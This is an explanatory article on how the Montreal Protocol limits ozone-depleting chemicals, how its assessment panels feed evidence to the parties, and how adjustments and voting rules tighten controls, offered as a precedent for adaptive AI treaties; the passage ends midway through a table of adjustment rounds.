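# The Montreal Protocol's adjustments and Kigali Amendment as a model for adaptive AI treaties

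## The ozone problem and the treaty of 1987

The Montreal Protocol is an international treaty that limits the production and trade of chemicals that destroy ozone in the upper atmosphere. Governments adopted it on 16 September 1987, and it took effect at the start of 1989. According to Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 3–7 November 2025* (2025), the treaty has 198 parties, which are the states, plus the European Union, that have accepted it as binding. The first version covered eight chemicals. The treaty now covers about a hundred, including a family of gases that barely affect ozone but warm the climate, which governments added through the Kigali Amendment of 2016.

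Few treaties have changed as often as the Montreal Protocol while staying in force. This makes it an obvious precedent for anyone drafting international rules on artificial intelligence, where evidence about harm is also likely to change after negotiations end. The original 1987 treaty was modest. It rested on a partly tested scientific theory and included a promise to halve the use of five gases.

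### How chlorine destroys ozone

Ozone is a molecule of three oxygen atoms. Most of it lies in the stratosphere, the layer of air that begins about 10 to 15 kilometres up, where it absorbs much of the sun's harmful ultraviolet radiation. Scientists measure the amount overhead in Dobson units. At ground-level pressure, 100 units would form a layer one millimetre thick, according to the US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA 2026). A normal column is around 300 units, or only three millimetres.

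Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) are compounds of carbon, chlorine and fluorine. Manufacturers liked them as refrigerants, spray-can propellants, solvents and foam-blowing gases because they do not burn, poison people or react with much. In 1974 Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland argued in the journal *Nature* that this stability was the trouble. Nothing in the lower atmosphere breaks CFCs down, so they drift upwards for years until they reach air where ultraviolet light is strong enough to split them. The split releases chlorine atoms, and a chlorine atom attacks ozone in two steps:

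Cl + O₃ → ClO + O₂

ClO + O → Cl + O₂

When the two lines are added together, the chlorine cancels out. One ozone molecule and one loose oxygen atom have become two molecules of ordinary oxygen, and the chlorine atom can react again, which makes this a catalytic cycle. A single chlorine atom can repeat the cycle many thousands of times before it ends up in a less reactive compound, which is why even a trace of chlorine matters. Bromine, which reaches the stratosphere mostly from methyl bromide and from fire-extinguishing gases called halons, takes part in similar cycles and destroys more ozone per atom.

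Molina and Rowland warned that continued use of CFCs would deplete the ozone layer after several decades, according to the summary of their paper in the Ozone Secretariat's *Handbook for the Vienna Convention for the Protection of the Ozone Layer* (2018). Nobody had yet measured a loss, but a few governments, including the United States, restricted CFC spray cans in the late 1970s based on the theory. Further action then stalled.

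In May 1985, Joseph Farman, Brian Gardiner and Jonathan Shanklin of the British Antarctic Survey reported that October ozone over their Antarctic station had fallen from about 300 Dobson units in the 1960s to about 200 by 1984. Models built on the 1974 chemistry had predicted a slow thinning over the whole globe, most of it high in the stratosphere. Instead, the hole appeared suddenly each spring in the lower stratosphere, where there are too few free oxygen atoms for the second step of the cycle to run at a significant rate.

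Farman and his colleagues suspected chlorine. Other researchers thought that changing winds might be lifting ozone-poor air from below, or that a peak in solar activity had produced nitrogen compounds that destroyed the ozone. The explanation turned out to involve both chlorine and clouds. In the dark of the Antarctic winter, a ring of strong winds called the polar vortex encloses air cold enough for thin clouds to form in the stratosphere. Reactions on the cloud particles turn chlorine from inactive compounds into forms that sunlight can break apart. When the sun returns in spring, chlorine monoxide molecules (the ClO in the equations above) pair up and light splits the pairs, releasing chlorine atoms again without the need for free oxygen atoms.

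In September 1987, the idea that chlorine was causing the ozone hole was still a hypothesis. While delegates met in Montreal, a research aircraft was flying into the hole from southern Chile, collecting the evidence that would tie the ozone loss to chlorine. The major international review of ozone trends appeared in 1988, a year after the signing, according to the chronology in NOAA's *Scientific Assessment of Ozone Depletion* (2022).

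The treaty's first rules rested on a theory of harm, an account of what causes the damage and how, that was right about the chemicals but incomplete about the mechanism. Fortunately, the missing cloud chemistry strengthened the case against CFCs and halons, and governments did not have to find different substances to control.

### A treaty without numbers, then one with them

Governments addressed the problem in two steps, beginning with the Vienna Convention for the Protection of the Ozone Layer, adopted on 22 March 1985. The convention committed them to research and systematic observation, to legal, scientific and technical cooperation, and to exchanging information. It also set up a conference of the parties and a procedure for adopting later protocols. It put no limit on any chemical, because negotiators had failed to agree on CFC controls.

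The paper reporting the Antarctic ozone hole came out two months after the Convention, so governments had agreed to the framework before they had heard of the hole. The foreword to the Ozone Secretariat's handbook is therefore not quite right to credit both the 1974 paper and the Antarctic discovery with bringing the Convention about. The discovery may well have sped up the second step, the 1987 Protocol.

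That second step was the Protocol, and it had numbers in it. Each party took its own 1986 figures as a starting point and accepted the following ceilings:

| Chemicals | Ceiling, as a share of the 1986 level | Starting |
|---|---|---|
| Five CFCs (CFC-11, -12, -113, -114 and -115) | 100% | July 1989 |
| | 80% | July 1993 |
| | 50% | July 1998 |
| Three halons (1211, 1301 and 2402) | 100% | 1992 |

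These limits were weak, and exceptions weakened them further. Under the original text (FCDO, 1990), a producing country could exceed its production ceiling by 10% of its 1986 output to supply developing countries or to take over production from another party. A country with CFC plants already under construction or under contract could add their future output to its 1986 figure, within a cap per head of population. This clause suited the Soviet Union. The treaty imposed a freeze on halons but no cut, and it did not limit carbon tetrachloride or methyl chloroform, two widely used solvents that also carry chlorine to the stratosphere.

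Even the 50% cut was provisional. A negotiating draft from the UN Environment Programme (UNEP) left its date undecided between eight and ten years after entry into force. The draft also allowed a two-thirds majority representing at least half of world consumption to cancel the cut. The final text kept a similar escape clause with a higher threshold.

The damage to the ozone layer would have kept growing even if CFC use had been halved. CFC-12 stays in the atmosphere for more than a century, so each year's releases add to nearly everything released before. At half the 1986 rate, emissions would still have far exceeded natural removal, and atmospheric chlorine would have kept rising for decades, though more slowly.

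The parties knew that they were acting before they had proof. In the preamble they recognised that emissions "can significantly deplete" the ozone layer, but did not declare that emissions had already done so, and they described their limits as precautionary. They also set the ultimate goal of eliminating emissions, based on "developments in scientific knowledge", and provided for expert panels to review the evidence at least every four years. Within a decade they had used these provisions to cut the CFC ceiling for developed countries to zero.

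### What the limits count

The preamble mentions emissions, but the treaty limits production and consumption because they are easier to measure. CFCs leak from millions of refrigerators, foams and spray cans, and no government can meter them all. But only a handful of chemical companies made the gases, and customs officers could count them at the border.

In its present wording, *The Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer* (1987) defines production as the amount a party makes, minus the amount it destroys by approved methods, minus the amount its factories use up entirely as feedstock, that is, as raw material for other chemicals. Recycled gas does not count as production. Consumption has a meaning that takes some getting used to:

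consumption = production + imports − exports

Under the Protocol, a chemical can count as consumed even if nobody uses it. An unopened drum of CFC-12 in a warehouse counts as consumed in the year it was manufactured or imported. The gas inside an imported refrigerator never counts toward the importing country's consumption, because the definition of a controlled substance (a chemical in one of the Protocol's annexes) excludes chemicals in finished products.

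A tonne of one chemical can do far more harm than a tonne of another, so the Protocol weights them. The ozone depletion potential (ODP) of a chemical is the ozone loss that a kilogram of it causes, relative to a kilogram of CFC-11. CFC-11 therefore has an ODP of exactly 1. CFC-113 has 0.8, and halon 1301 has 10. A party multiplies its tonnage of each chemical in a group by that chemical's ODP and adds up the results, and the total is its calculated level:

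calculated level = Σ (tonnes of chemical × ODP of chemical)

Take an invented country that dealt in two CFCs in 1986. It made 1,000 tonnes of CFC-11 and exported 300, which leaves 700 tonnes of consumption. It made 500 tonnes of CFC-113 and imported 100, which comes to 600. Its calculated level of consumption was

(700 × 1.0) + (600 × 0.8) = 700 + 480 = 1,180 ODP-tonnes.

That figure is the country's baseline, the past level from which its required cuts are measured. The 50% step requires it to get down to 590 ODP-tonnes, but the country can choose how. It could halve its use of both gases, or it could give up CFC-11 and keep using all 600 tonnes of CFC-113, which count as 480 ODP-tonnes. Because the limit applies to the whole group of CFCs, industry can cut first wherever cutting is cheapest. The country cannot trade CFCs against halons, which have a separate limit.

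The same calculation can measure climate damage if each gas is weighted by its global warming potential (GWP). GWP is the warming that a kilogram of a gas causes over a set period, 100 years in the Protocol, relative to a kilogram of carbon dioxide. The parties did not need this measure in 1987, but it became necessary because of the substances that replaced CFCs.

Controls on CFCs pushed manufacturers first towards hydrochlorofluorocarbons (HCFCs) and then towards hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs). HCFC molecules contain hydrogen, which makes them vulnerable to reactions in the lower atmosphere, so most of their chlorine never gets as far as the stratosphere. HFCs contain no chlorine at all. One common refrigerant from each generation, with the values in the Protocol's annexes, gives a fair idea of the progression:

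| Generation | Example | ODP | GWP over 100 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| CFCs | CFC-12 | 1.0 | 10,900 |
| HCFCs | HCFC-22 | 0.055 | 1,810 |
| HFCs | HFC-134a | 0 | 1,430 |

Each replacement did less harm to both the ozone layer and the climate than the last. But a kilogram of HFC-134a still warms the climate as much as 1.4 tonnes of carbon dioxide, and demand for cooling was growing fast.

Article 5 of the Protocol also allowed a developing country that consumed less than 0.3 kilograms of the controlled chemicals per head to delay each deadline by ten years and increase its use in the meantime. Nearly every schedule in the treaty now sets later dates for these countries, known as Article 5 parties, than for the rest. Funding to help them comply came later.

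### The ozone layer in 2026

The Ozone Secretariat reports that the treaty's executive secretary, Meg Seki, said at the November 2026 Meeting of the Parties, where the parties take decisions each year, that 99.5% of ozone-depleting substances had been phased out. The atmosphere responds far more slowly than industry. Levels of these substances in the Antarctic stratosphere peaked around 2000 and have since fallen about a third of the way back to their levels before the ozone hole, according to the World Meteorological Organization's *Small and short-lived 2025 ozone hole confirms long-term recovery trend*.

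"Recovery" usually means a return to the ozone levels of 1980. The 2022 assessment from NOAA and its international partners projects recovery around 2040 for the average over most of the world, around 2045 in the Arctic and around 2066 in the Antarctic. Outside the Antarctic, these dates depend heavily on models, because there were only limited signs that total ozone had begun to rise, and the assessment placed low confidence in them. Recovery could also come later than projected. *Continuing Industrial Emissions are Delaying the Recovery of the Stratospheric Ozone Layer* (Reimann, Western and colleagues, 2026) traces a delay to chemicals that escape from exempt feedstock uses. The full report of the next assessment is due at the end of 2026.

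Scientists define the ozone hole as the area where the ozone column falls below 220 Dobson units (Kovac, 2026, *The hole in the ozone layer is healing*). Between 7 September and 13 October 2026, the hole averaged 25 million square kilometres, more than twice the size of the United States and the seventh-largest in 48 years of monitoring. WMO (2026) ranks the previous year's hole as the fourth or fifth weakest since 1992.

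Changes in chlorine cannot explain a swing like that. The 2022 assessment put the decline in chlorine from controlled substances at about 15 parts per trillion a year, or about half a percent of a total somewhat over 3,000. The weather changes much more from one spring to the next. NOAA scientists found that the large-scale atmospheric waves that usually disturb the polar vortex were unusually weak in August and September 2026, so the vortex stayed large and the area cold enough for ozone-destroying clouds grew with it. The same reasoning applies to 2025, and the size of the hole in a single year proves neither recovery nor failure.

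A better test is to compare the hole with what the same weather would have produced with more chlorine in the air. Paul Newman, who long led NASA's ozone research team, estimates that at the chemical levels of 2000 the 2026 hole would have been about 3.5 million square kilometres larger. The hole was also shallower than the worst ones. The lowest reading over the South Pole was 105 Dobson units, compared with the record low of 92 in October 2006, according to CIRES's *NOAA, NASA rank 2026 ozone hole among 10 largest on record* (2026). In recent years the hole has been opening later in the season, which Newman takes as a sign that the ozone layer is healing.

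## The assessment panels: how evidence reaches the parties

Estimates like Newman's reach governments through a set process. Article 6 of the Protocol commits the parties to reviewing, every few years, whether their limits still fit the evidence. The parties ordered the 2022 assessment under that article, and Newman was one of the four co-chairs of the scientific panel that produced it.

### What Article 6 requires

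The Ozone Secretariat's *Article 6* gives the text now in force, which amounts to a cycle of four steps:

1. At least a year before each assessment, the parties convene panels of experts on the science, the environmental effects, the technology and the economics.
2. The parties decide who sits on the panels and what their terms of reference are.
3. Within a year, the panels send their conclusions to the parties through the Ozone Secretariat, the treaty's administrative office.
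4. The parties assess their control measures in the light of those conclusions. They first had to do this in 1990 and must repeat it at least every four years.

The parties must carry out the assessment, using material the experts supply. The article does not oblige any government to tighten a limit, whatever the panels find. Tightening a limit requires a separate decision and, if consensus fails, a vote.

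UNEP started the panels in 1988 rather than waiting until 1990, according to the Ozone Secretariat's history in *Assessment Panels*, and the first Meeting of the Parties approved them a year later. There were four panels until the technology and economics panels merged in 1990. Under the instructions in the Secretariat's *Annex VI*, the panels had to finish ten months before the parties' second meeting and write executive summaries of about ten pages that policymakers could follow. The technical panel also had to explore every option for phasing out the controlled chemicals, so experts were working out how to end the use of these chemicals before the treaty required it.

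In practice the work takes much longer than the single year in step three. The parties set the terms for the 2022 reports in November 2019 and gave the panels until the end of 2022. The parties also order special reports between the main assessments when a question cannot wait that long. In 2021 the scientific panel published one on unexpected emissions of CFC-11. HFC-23, a very strong greenhouse gas that comes mostly from making HCFC-22, has needed several. The Ozone Secretariat's *Plenary presentations* include the scientific and technology panels' answers to the parties' 2023 request about HFC-23, and the parties asked for more work on it in 2025 and again in November 2026. The technology panel also issues a progress report every year, and any panel may raise a significant development without a request.

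### Who writes the reports

The Scientific Assessment Panel (SAP) covers the ozone layer and atmospheric chemistry. Its co-chairs assemble a new team for each assessment. About 230 scientists from 30 countries helped prepare and review the 2022 edition. The Environmental Effects Assessment Panel (EEAP) studies how ozone loss affects human health and the environment. The Technology and Economic Assessment Panel (TEAP) assesses whether people can do without a controlled chemical, and at what cost.

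TEAP has the most elaborate structure, which the Ozone Secretariat's *TEAP Primer* describes. Five technical options committees of about 20 members each do most of the detailed work. They cover foams, fire suppression, methyl bromide, medical and chemical uses, and refrigeration together with air conditioning and heat pumps. Each committee's two co-chairs also sit on TEAP. For a question of limited duration, TEAP can set up a temporary task force and bring in outsiders.

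Governments nominate TEAP's members, and the Meeting of the Parties appoints them for terms of up to four years. In 2025, the parties reappointed Marta Pizano of Colombia as co-chair of the methyl bromide committee for another four years, according to the treaty database InforMEA. Governments have less say over the committees' ordinary members, whom the committee co-chairs choose in consultation with TEAP. About half the seats on both TEAP and its committees should go to people from Article 5 parties. The Technology and Economic Assessment Panel (2026) listed 21 members in its May progress report, 10 of them from Article 5 parties.

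The experts volunteer their time. The treaty's trust fund helps with travel for those from developing countries, and the rest depend on their employers or governments.

### How far governments can change the text

Only TEAP members and people they designate see the drafts, and no observers attend the meetings. Members may not take instructions from a government, a company or a campaign group. They work by consensus but must record minority views. When a committee finishes a report, TEAP may attach comments but may not change the text, except for editorial and factual corrections that the committee's co-chairs accept. Governments receive the finished report, but they have some indirect leverage because a TEAP member needs a new government nomination to serve another term.

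SAP consults governments more at the start. For the 2022 assessment, the co-chairs considered governments' suggestions for authors, and policymakers could comment on a draft outline. Scientists handled the later stages. More than 100 reviewers submitted over 3,500 comments on the first drafts of the chapters. According to NOAA, 74 steering committee members, authors, reviewers and invited experts met in Geneva in July 2022 and approved the executive summary line by line. Some worked for government agencies, but nobody was there to negotiate for a country.

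The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN body that assesses climate research, also approves its summaries line by line, but governments do the approving. Scientists draft a summary for policymakers, and national delegates then go through it in a plenary session where every sentence needs consensus. The scientists attend and can refuse wording that contradicts their chapters, but they cannot make the delegates keep a sentence. In 2014, delegates reviewing the summary on cutting emissions removed figures that grouped countries' emissions by income, although the material stayed in the underlying report.

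One advantage of the IPCC's method is that a government that has approved every line of the summary can hardly dispute it afterwards. The ozone panels get no such commitment, but ozone negotiators who dislike a finding cannot weaken it before the public sees it. They have to challenge it at a meeting, in front of the people who wrote it.

The negotiators can write the questions that the panels answer. In July 2026, delegates at the Open-ended Working Group, the mid-year meeting that prepares the parties' decisions, questioned a TEAP task force about how much money developing countries would need to meet their obligations. According to the Ozone Secretariat's *Report of the forty-eighth meeting of the Open-ended Working Group* (2026), the task force said that its terms of reference called for a model of compliance costs, so it had calculated the required HFC cuts from each country's baseline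 instead of from actual consumption. It said it would take a different approach if the parties told it which one. The choice of starting point affects the estimate, so the parties have real influence over the answer, but anyone can see that influence by reading the terms of reference.

### The 2026 scientific assessment

The newest assessment is the eleventh in SAP's series. NOAA names its co-chairs as Lucy Carpenter of the University of York, David Fahey of NOAA, Kenneth Jucks of NASA and Bonfils Safari of the University of Rwanda. It covers ozone-depleting chemicals, HFCs, ozone itself and its links with climate. It also deals with proposals to cool the planet by spraying reflective particles into the stratosphere, which could damage the ozone layer. The main dates in NOAA's schedule were these:

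| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| 2024 | Scientists comment on a discussion paper; the organisers choose lead authors |
| April 2025 | Authors hand in rough drafts and meet in York |
| September–October 2025 | Outside experts review the first full drafts |
| January 2026 | Second drafts due |
| Late April 2026 | Outside experts review the second drafts |
| 1 June 2026 | Deadline for journals to accept any paper that the assessment cites |
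| 20–24 July 2026 | Panel review of the executive summary in Geneva |
| September 2026 | Executive summary goes to the Secretariat |
| 31 December 2026 | Full report due |

The executive summary runs to 55 pages, more than five times the length that the parties asked for in 1989.

The parties will take up the full report in 2027, first at the mid-year working group and then at their yearly meeting. A paper accepted on the last possible day in June 2026 will therefore wait well over a year before it can support a decision by this route. A paper accepted a week later missed the assessment and may have to wait for the next one, around 2030, unless the panel raises the matter sooner or the parties order a special report.

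This process is slow, but it allows two rounds of outside review and follows a fixed schedule. Governments know years ahead when the next full assessment will arrive and can plan negotiations around it. NOAA's chronology shows this pattern in the early years, when a 1989 assessment preceded the London changes to the treaty in 1990 and a 1991 assessment preceded the Copenhagen changes in 1992.

### Comparing options by recovery date

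A delegate deciding whether to support a new limit needs more than a trend in parts per trillion. The useful question is how much sooner the ozone layer would recover if the limit passed. SAP answers it with a measure called equivalent effective stratospheric chlorine, or EESC. Whereas the ODP compares chemicals kilogram for kilogram, EESC adds up the ozone-destroying power of all the long-lived chlorine and bromine gases in the stratosphere at a given time. In simple form:

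EESC = Σ (n × f × c) for chlorine gases + 60 × Σ (n × f × c) for bromine gases

Here c is the concentration of a gas in the lower atmosphere a few years earlier, since air takes time to rise into the stratosphere. The variable n is the number of chlorine or bromine atoms in each molecule, and f is the fraction of the gas that has broken apart and released them. The factor of 60 accounts for the greater damage a bromine atom does compared with a chlorine atom.

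Suppose the air contains 200 parts per trillion of a CFC with three chlorine atoms per molecule, and half of the CFC has broken apart. It contributes 200 × 3 × 0.5 = 300 parts per trillion to EESC. Suppose the air also contains 3 parts per trillion of a halon with one bromine atom per molecule, and 30% of the halon has broken apart. With bromine's weighting of 60, the halon adds 3 × 1 × 0.3 × 60 = 54 parts per trillion. The air contains almost 70 times as much of the CFC as of the halon, but the halon still contributes more than a sixth as much to EESC.

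To compare policies, the scientists first project EESC on the assumption that every party complies with the existing rules. They note the year in which it falls back to its 1980 level over the middle latitudes. Then they remove one source of emissions, run the projection again and see how far the date moves. The 2022 assessment includes these results:

| Change to the projection | Return of EESC to its 1980 level |
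|---|---|
| All emissions of long-lived ozone-depleting chemicals from human activity stop in 2023 | About 16 years earlier |
| All future emissions linked to feedstocks stop | Almost 4 years earlier |
| Methyl bromide emissions from quarantine and pre-shipment fumigation stop | About 2 years earlier |
| The stock of CFC-11 in existing products is a million tonnes larger than assumed | Almost 4 years later |

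The 16 years is the most that any set of controls could gain, and nobody could achieve all of it. It comes mainly from chemicals already inside old refrigerators, foams and fire extinguishers, which scientists call banks. A limit on new production does not affect these banks, so a government that wanted those years would have to pay people to collect and destroy old gas. The feedstock and fumigation rows are closer to what the treaty ordinarily deals with, because they concern uses that the parties have chosen to exempt.

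Banks are also the weak point of the method, since nobody can measure how much gas remains in the world's old insulation. In 2022 the scientists used a new model that produced larger bank estimates, and this was the main reason the projected return of EESC was six years later than in the 2018 assessment. The differences between scenarios within one assessment are more reliable than the dates themselves, although the 16-year figure also depends on the bank estimates.

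EESC also leaves out gases that contain no chlorine or bromine, such as nitrous oxide, which comes largely from farming and destroys ozone through nitrogen chemistry. For these gases, SAP reports the change in ozone directly. It estimated that cutting nitrous oxide emissions by 3% would add about half a Dobson unit to the global average between 2023 and 2070. Stopping all the emissions in the first row of the table would add about 2 units, a comparison the parties could not have made from EESC alone.

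### Whether substitutes exist

SAP can tell a delegate that ending quarantine fumigation with methyl bromide would bring recovery forward by two years. TEAP assesses whether a port could still kill the beetles in a shipload of timber. With only a scientific panel, the parties to a treaty could rank their options but wouldn't know which ones anyone could carry out.

The Technology and Economic Assessment Panel reviews alternatives one use at a time. For quarantine, its 2026 progress report covers six chemical alternatives, including phosphine and ethyl formate, as well as heat and cold treatment, irradiation, altered storage atmospheres and removing bark from timber. Separate chapters deal with halons in aircraft, propellants in asthma inhalers, and the various kinds of refrigeration and air conditioning. This matters because a substitute for HFCs can rarely be judged apart from its use. A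 gas that works in a household refrigerator may be too flammable for a large building, and an inhaler propellant needs approval from medicines regulators.

The same approach governs requests to keep using a chemical after its phase-out date. For methyl bromide, a government must apply by 24 January and show that losing the chemical would significantly disrupt a market, and that no alternative is both technically and economically feasible for the crop and acceptable for health and the environment. The methyl bromide committee normally publishes a first recommendation in May, delegates discuss it in June or July, and the committee issues a final version before the parties decide at the end of the year.

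TEAP may recommend whether a request meets criteria the parties have set, but it may not recommend policy or judge national plans. For example, Canada submitted a method for destroying controlled gases in an electric arc with steam, and TEAP's medical and chemicals committee evaluated it in the May 2026 progress report. In July the working group forwarded a draft decision, which the Ozone Secretariat put before the yearly meeting, and in November the parties approved the method for concentrated CFCs, HCFCs and HFCs. Approval has legal weight because a party may subtract from its production figure only gas destroyed by an approved method.

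Some questions need both panels. If a government suspects that an unlisted chemical harms ozone and could go into large-scale production, it can notify the Secretariat. SAP estimates the chemical's ozone depletion potential and passes the figure to TEAP, which looks at how much of the chemical industry uses or might use, what could replace it and what the parties might do. This procedure gives the parties advice on a chemical that the treaty does not yet control, but it cannot add the chemical to the treaty.

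### Experts from industry

Many of the people who know whether a substitute works are employed by companies that sell it or whose products it would replace. TEAP's 2026 report carries a disclaimer on behalf of the members and "the companies and organizations that employ them". The complaint is that an engineer has a reason to judge an alternative immature if their employer makes an HFC, or ready if their employer has patented it. Because committees meet in private, outsiders cannot see which arguments prevailed.

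The argument for having industry experts on the panels is that nobody else has the knowledge. Companies hold the test results and cost figures needed to judge whether a new foam insulates as well as the old one, or whether a factory can switch within three years. A committee of academics would have to ask the same engineers, without colleagues from rival firms present to contradict them. This argument is good as long as there are rivals, but weaker where a whole industry wants the same thing, such as a later deadline.

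TEAP's rules try to manage conflicts of interest through disclosure. The Ozone Secretariat lists the interests that members must declare every year, including patents, shares, jobs, consultancies and paid research. The rules also cover the interests of a member's partner and dependants. Advising a government on the Protocol counts too, so the rules recognise sources of bias other than commercial interests. Members must report any material change within 30 days. They may withhold commercially confidential details, but they must say so and stay out of all discussions and decisions on the subject.

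A member has a conflict of interest if a reasonable person would think that a current interest significantly impairs the member's objectivity or gives someone an unfair advantage. Strong opinions and jobs the member has already left do not count. If talks and, if necessary, an outside mediator fail to settle a dispute, three-quarters of the other TEAP members can exclude a colleague from a defined area of work. TEAP needs only a two-thirds majority to dismiss a member altogether.

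These rules are fairly strict as written, but they rely on members to report their own interests and on colleagues to enforce the consequences. The better safeguard may be that other people can test TEAP's conclusions. If a committee reports that no alternative exists and a company is already selling one, that company's government has a strong reason to point this out at the next meeting.

### The 2026 changes to TEAP

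TEAP's committees developed around the chemicals of the 1980s and 1990s, and some of that work has shrunk. Money is also short. In July 2026 Seki, the executive secretary, projected that if the Secretariat collects three-quarters of the contributions due and spends 85% of its budget, its cash would fall below the required reserve by 2031 and it would no longer be able to operate.

At their November meeting in Kigali, the parties responded with several cost-saving measures, according to the Ozone Secretariat's summary. They restructured the medical and chemicals committee, limited reporting by the methyl bromide and foams committees to once every two years unless the parties need something sooner, and reduced the number of some in-person technical meetings. TEAP will present its progress report online. The working group where delegates question the panels will last four days instead of five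 in 2027, as a trial.

The parties had already trimmed TEAP's reporting in 2018, when they told it to cover several topics, including new ozone-depleting substances, only when it had new information. Some of the latest cuts look equally harmless. The methyl bromide committee was once busy with requests for exemptions, but by the 2022 assessment the uses those requests covered made up only about 1% of reported production of the chemical. Nearly all the rest went to quarantine and pre-shipment fumigation, where use had barely changed in two decades.

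The change to the foams committee is harder to judge. Insulating foam was the likely destination of much of the CFC-11 that factories made illegally in the 2010s, after the official phase-out. A report every two years gives a similar problem more time to grow before the committee describes it. Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 13–17 July 2026* (2026) also points to an expanding workload for the treaty's institutions. The parties can still request an extra report at any time, but they would first have to suspect that they need one.

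## Adjustments: tightening limits without a new ratification

The parties can act quickly on the panels' findings about chemicals already on the treaty's lists by adopting an adjustment, which changes the size or date of a required cut. The adjustment binds every party already subject to those controls, including any that opposed it, and no national parliament has to ratify it.

A change to a treaty normally binds only the governments that ratify it, and ratification can take years. At their London meeting in June 1990, the parties to the Montreal Protocol adopted both an amendment, which needed ratification, and adjustments, which did not. The adjustments took effect for all parties just over eight months later. The amendment took more than two years, and only 65 parties had ratified it by the end of July 1993, according to the Ozone Secretariat's *Handbook for the Montreal Protocol on Substances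 that Deplete the Ozone Layer* (1993).

### What paragraph 9 allows

The power to adjust comes from paragraph 9 of Article 2. The 1987 wording, in the Ozone Secretariat's *Article 2*, covers the ozone depletion potentials of listed chemicals and the scope, amount and timing of cuts in production and consumption. The Ozone Secretariat's *The Kigali Amendment (2016)* adds global warming potentials.

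Changing a chemical's ODP does not always change how much of it is permitted. In 1995 the parties lowered methyl bromide's ODP from 0.7 to 0.6, so 1,000 tonnes counted as 600 ODP-tonnes instead of 700. Because methyl bromide has its own limit, each country's baseline fell in the same proportion and the permitted tonnage stayed the same. If several chemicals shared a limit, changing one chemical's ODP would change how much of that limit each tonne used, relative to the others.

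The parties need an amendment, rather than an adjustment, to add a chemical. They also cannot use an adjustment to bind a government to tighter versions of controls it never accepted. When they adjusted the HCFC limits in 2007, 178 of the 191 parties had ratified the amendment that introduced those limits, according to Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 17–21 September 2007* (2007).

The procedure has five steps:

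1. The Secretariat sends the proposal to all parties at least six months before the meeting that will consider it.
2. At the meeting, the parties make every effort to reach consensus.
3. If that fails, they may vote as a last resort.
4. The depositary, who is the UN Secretary-General, notifies every party of the decision.
5. The adjustment takes effect six months after that notification, unless the decision sets a different date.

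Paragraph 9 also requires the parties to base adjustments on the Article 6 assessments, but this is a weak test. In each adjustment from 1990 to 2007, the parties repeated the phrase "on the basis of the assessments" without specifying which finding they meant, and no outside body checks whether the assessments support the change. A government that wants to move faster than the agreed schedule does not need an adjustment, because Article 2 allows every party to set stricter limits at home.

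### Consensus, and the vote behind it

Under the 1987 rule, an adjustment that failed to win consensus needed the votes of two-thirds of the parties present and voting, and those parties had to represent at least half of total consumption of the controlled chemicals. This gave the largest users, which in 1987 were developed countries, a veto. If the rule had stayed in place, the veto would have passed to the countries still using the most as developed countries cut their use to zero and developing countries increased theirs under the later deadlines of Article 5.

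The London Amendment, set out in the Ozone Secretariat's *Annex II* (1990), removed the consumption test. A proposal still needs two-thirds of all votes, and now also needs a majority of the Article 5 parties voting and a majority of the other parties voting.

Suppose 150 parties vote, 110 of them Article 5 parties and 40 of them others. The proposal needs:

- 100 votes in total (two-thirds of 150)
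- 56 votes from the 110 Article 5 parties
- 21 votes from the 40 other parties

Twenty of the 40 can therefore block it, although they cast only 13% of the votes. The separate Article 5 majority adds nothing here, because even if all 40 of the others vote in favour, the proposal needs 60 Article 5 votes to reach 100, more than the 56 required for that majority. Developing countries can block a proposal under the two-thirds rule, since any 51 votes against are enough. The separate majority would help them only at a meeting where they had less than about twice as many votes as the others, so in practice the 1990 reform mainly protects the smaller group.

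The parties appear never to have held such a vote. They adopted even the hard-fought 2007 HCFC deal by consensus, according to *Landmark Agreement To Strengthen Montreal Protocol Provides Powerful Climate Mitigation*. When they deadlocked in November 2003 over a different kind of decision, exemptions for methyl bromide, they called an extraordinary meeting for the following March to continue negotiating.

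The option to vote may influence negotiations even when no vote is held. A government that expects to lose has a reason to bargain early for money or a later deadline, and one delegation cannot block the others indefinitely. The parties to the UN climate convention have never agreed on a general voting rule, so a determined objector there has far more leverage. It is difficult to say how much the threat of a vote has helped the ozone parties reach consensus, since they have also had a fund to pay for concessions.

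### How fast an adjustment can bind

Under the default rules, an adjustment takes slightly more than 12 months at minimum to go from proposal to binding force. The two six-month periods account for a year, and the meeting and the depositary's paperwork add the rest.

The dates in the United Nations' *Adjustments to the Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer* (1995) provide a check on this. The meeting opened in Vienna on 5 December 1995, so proposals had to reach the parties by 5 June. The parties adopted the adjustments on 7 December, the depositary sent the notification on 5 February 1996, and most of the changes took effect on 5 August 1996, eight months after adoption and 14 months after the deadline for proposals. The new ODP for methyl bromide took effect on 1 January 1997 because the parties had chosen a later date for it.

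The depositary's part took 60 days in that round and 79 days in the next, going by the United Nations' *Adjustments to the Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer* (1997). In 2018 it took 42 days, according to the United Nations' *Adoption of Adjustments* (2018).

Acting on a scientific finding can easily take longer than 14 months. If scientists publish it in June and the parties meet in November, the deadline for proposals has already passed. The proposal goes to the following year's meeting, and the adjustment takes effect around the middle of the year after that, about two years after publication. In an emergency, the parties could call an extraordinary meeting and set an earlier starting date in the decision, but they would still have to give six months' notice of the proposal.

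### The seven rounds

The parties adopted seven rounds of adjustments between 1990 and 2018. The legal texts contain little about evidence, so the last column gives the main finding or reason circulating at the time.

| Meeting | In force | Main changes | Finding or reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| London, 1990 | 7 March 1991 | CFCs: 50% cut moved from 1998 to 1995, and a new end date of 2000. Halons: a freeze became a phase-out by 2000 | The 1989 assessment tied the ozone hole to chlorine and bromine; the 1987 cuts would not stop chlorine from rising |
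| Copenhagen, 1992 | 22 September 1993 | End dates moved to 1996 for CFCs and carbon tetrachloride (from 2000) and methyl chloroform (from 2005), and to 1994 for halons (from 2000) | The 1991 assessment found ozone loss over the middle latitudes in spring and summer as well as winter |
| Vienna, 1995 | 5 August 1996 | Methyl bromide: a freeze became a phase-out by 2010 in developed countries. HCFCs: first dates for Article 5 parties, a freeze in 2016 and an end in 2040 | The 1994 assessment confirmed methyl bromide as a significant ozone depleter |
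| Montreal, 1997 | 5 June 1998 | Methyl bromide: end date moved from 2010 to 2005 in developed countries, and first set at 2015 for Article 5 parties | Experts had identified alternatives for most uses |
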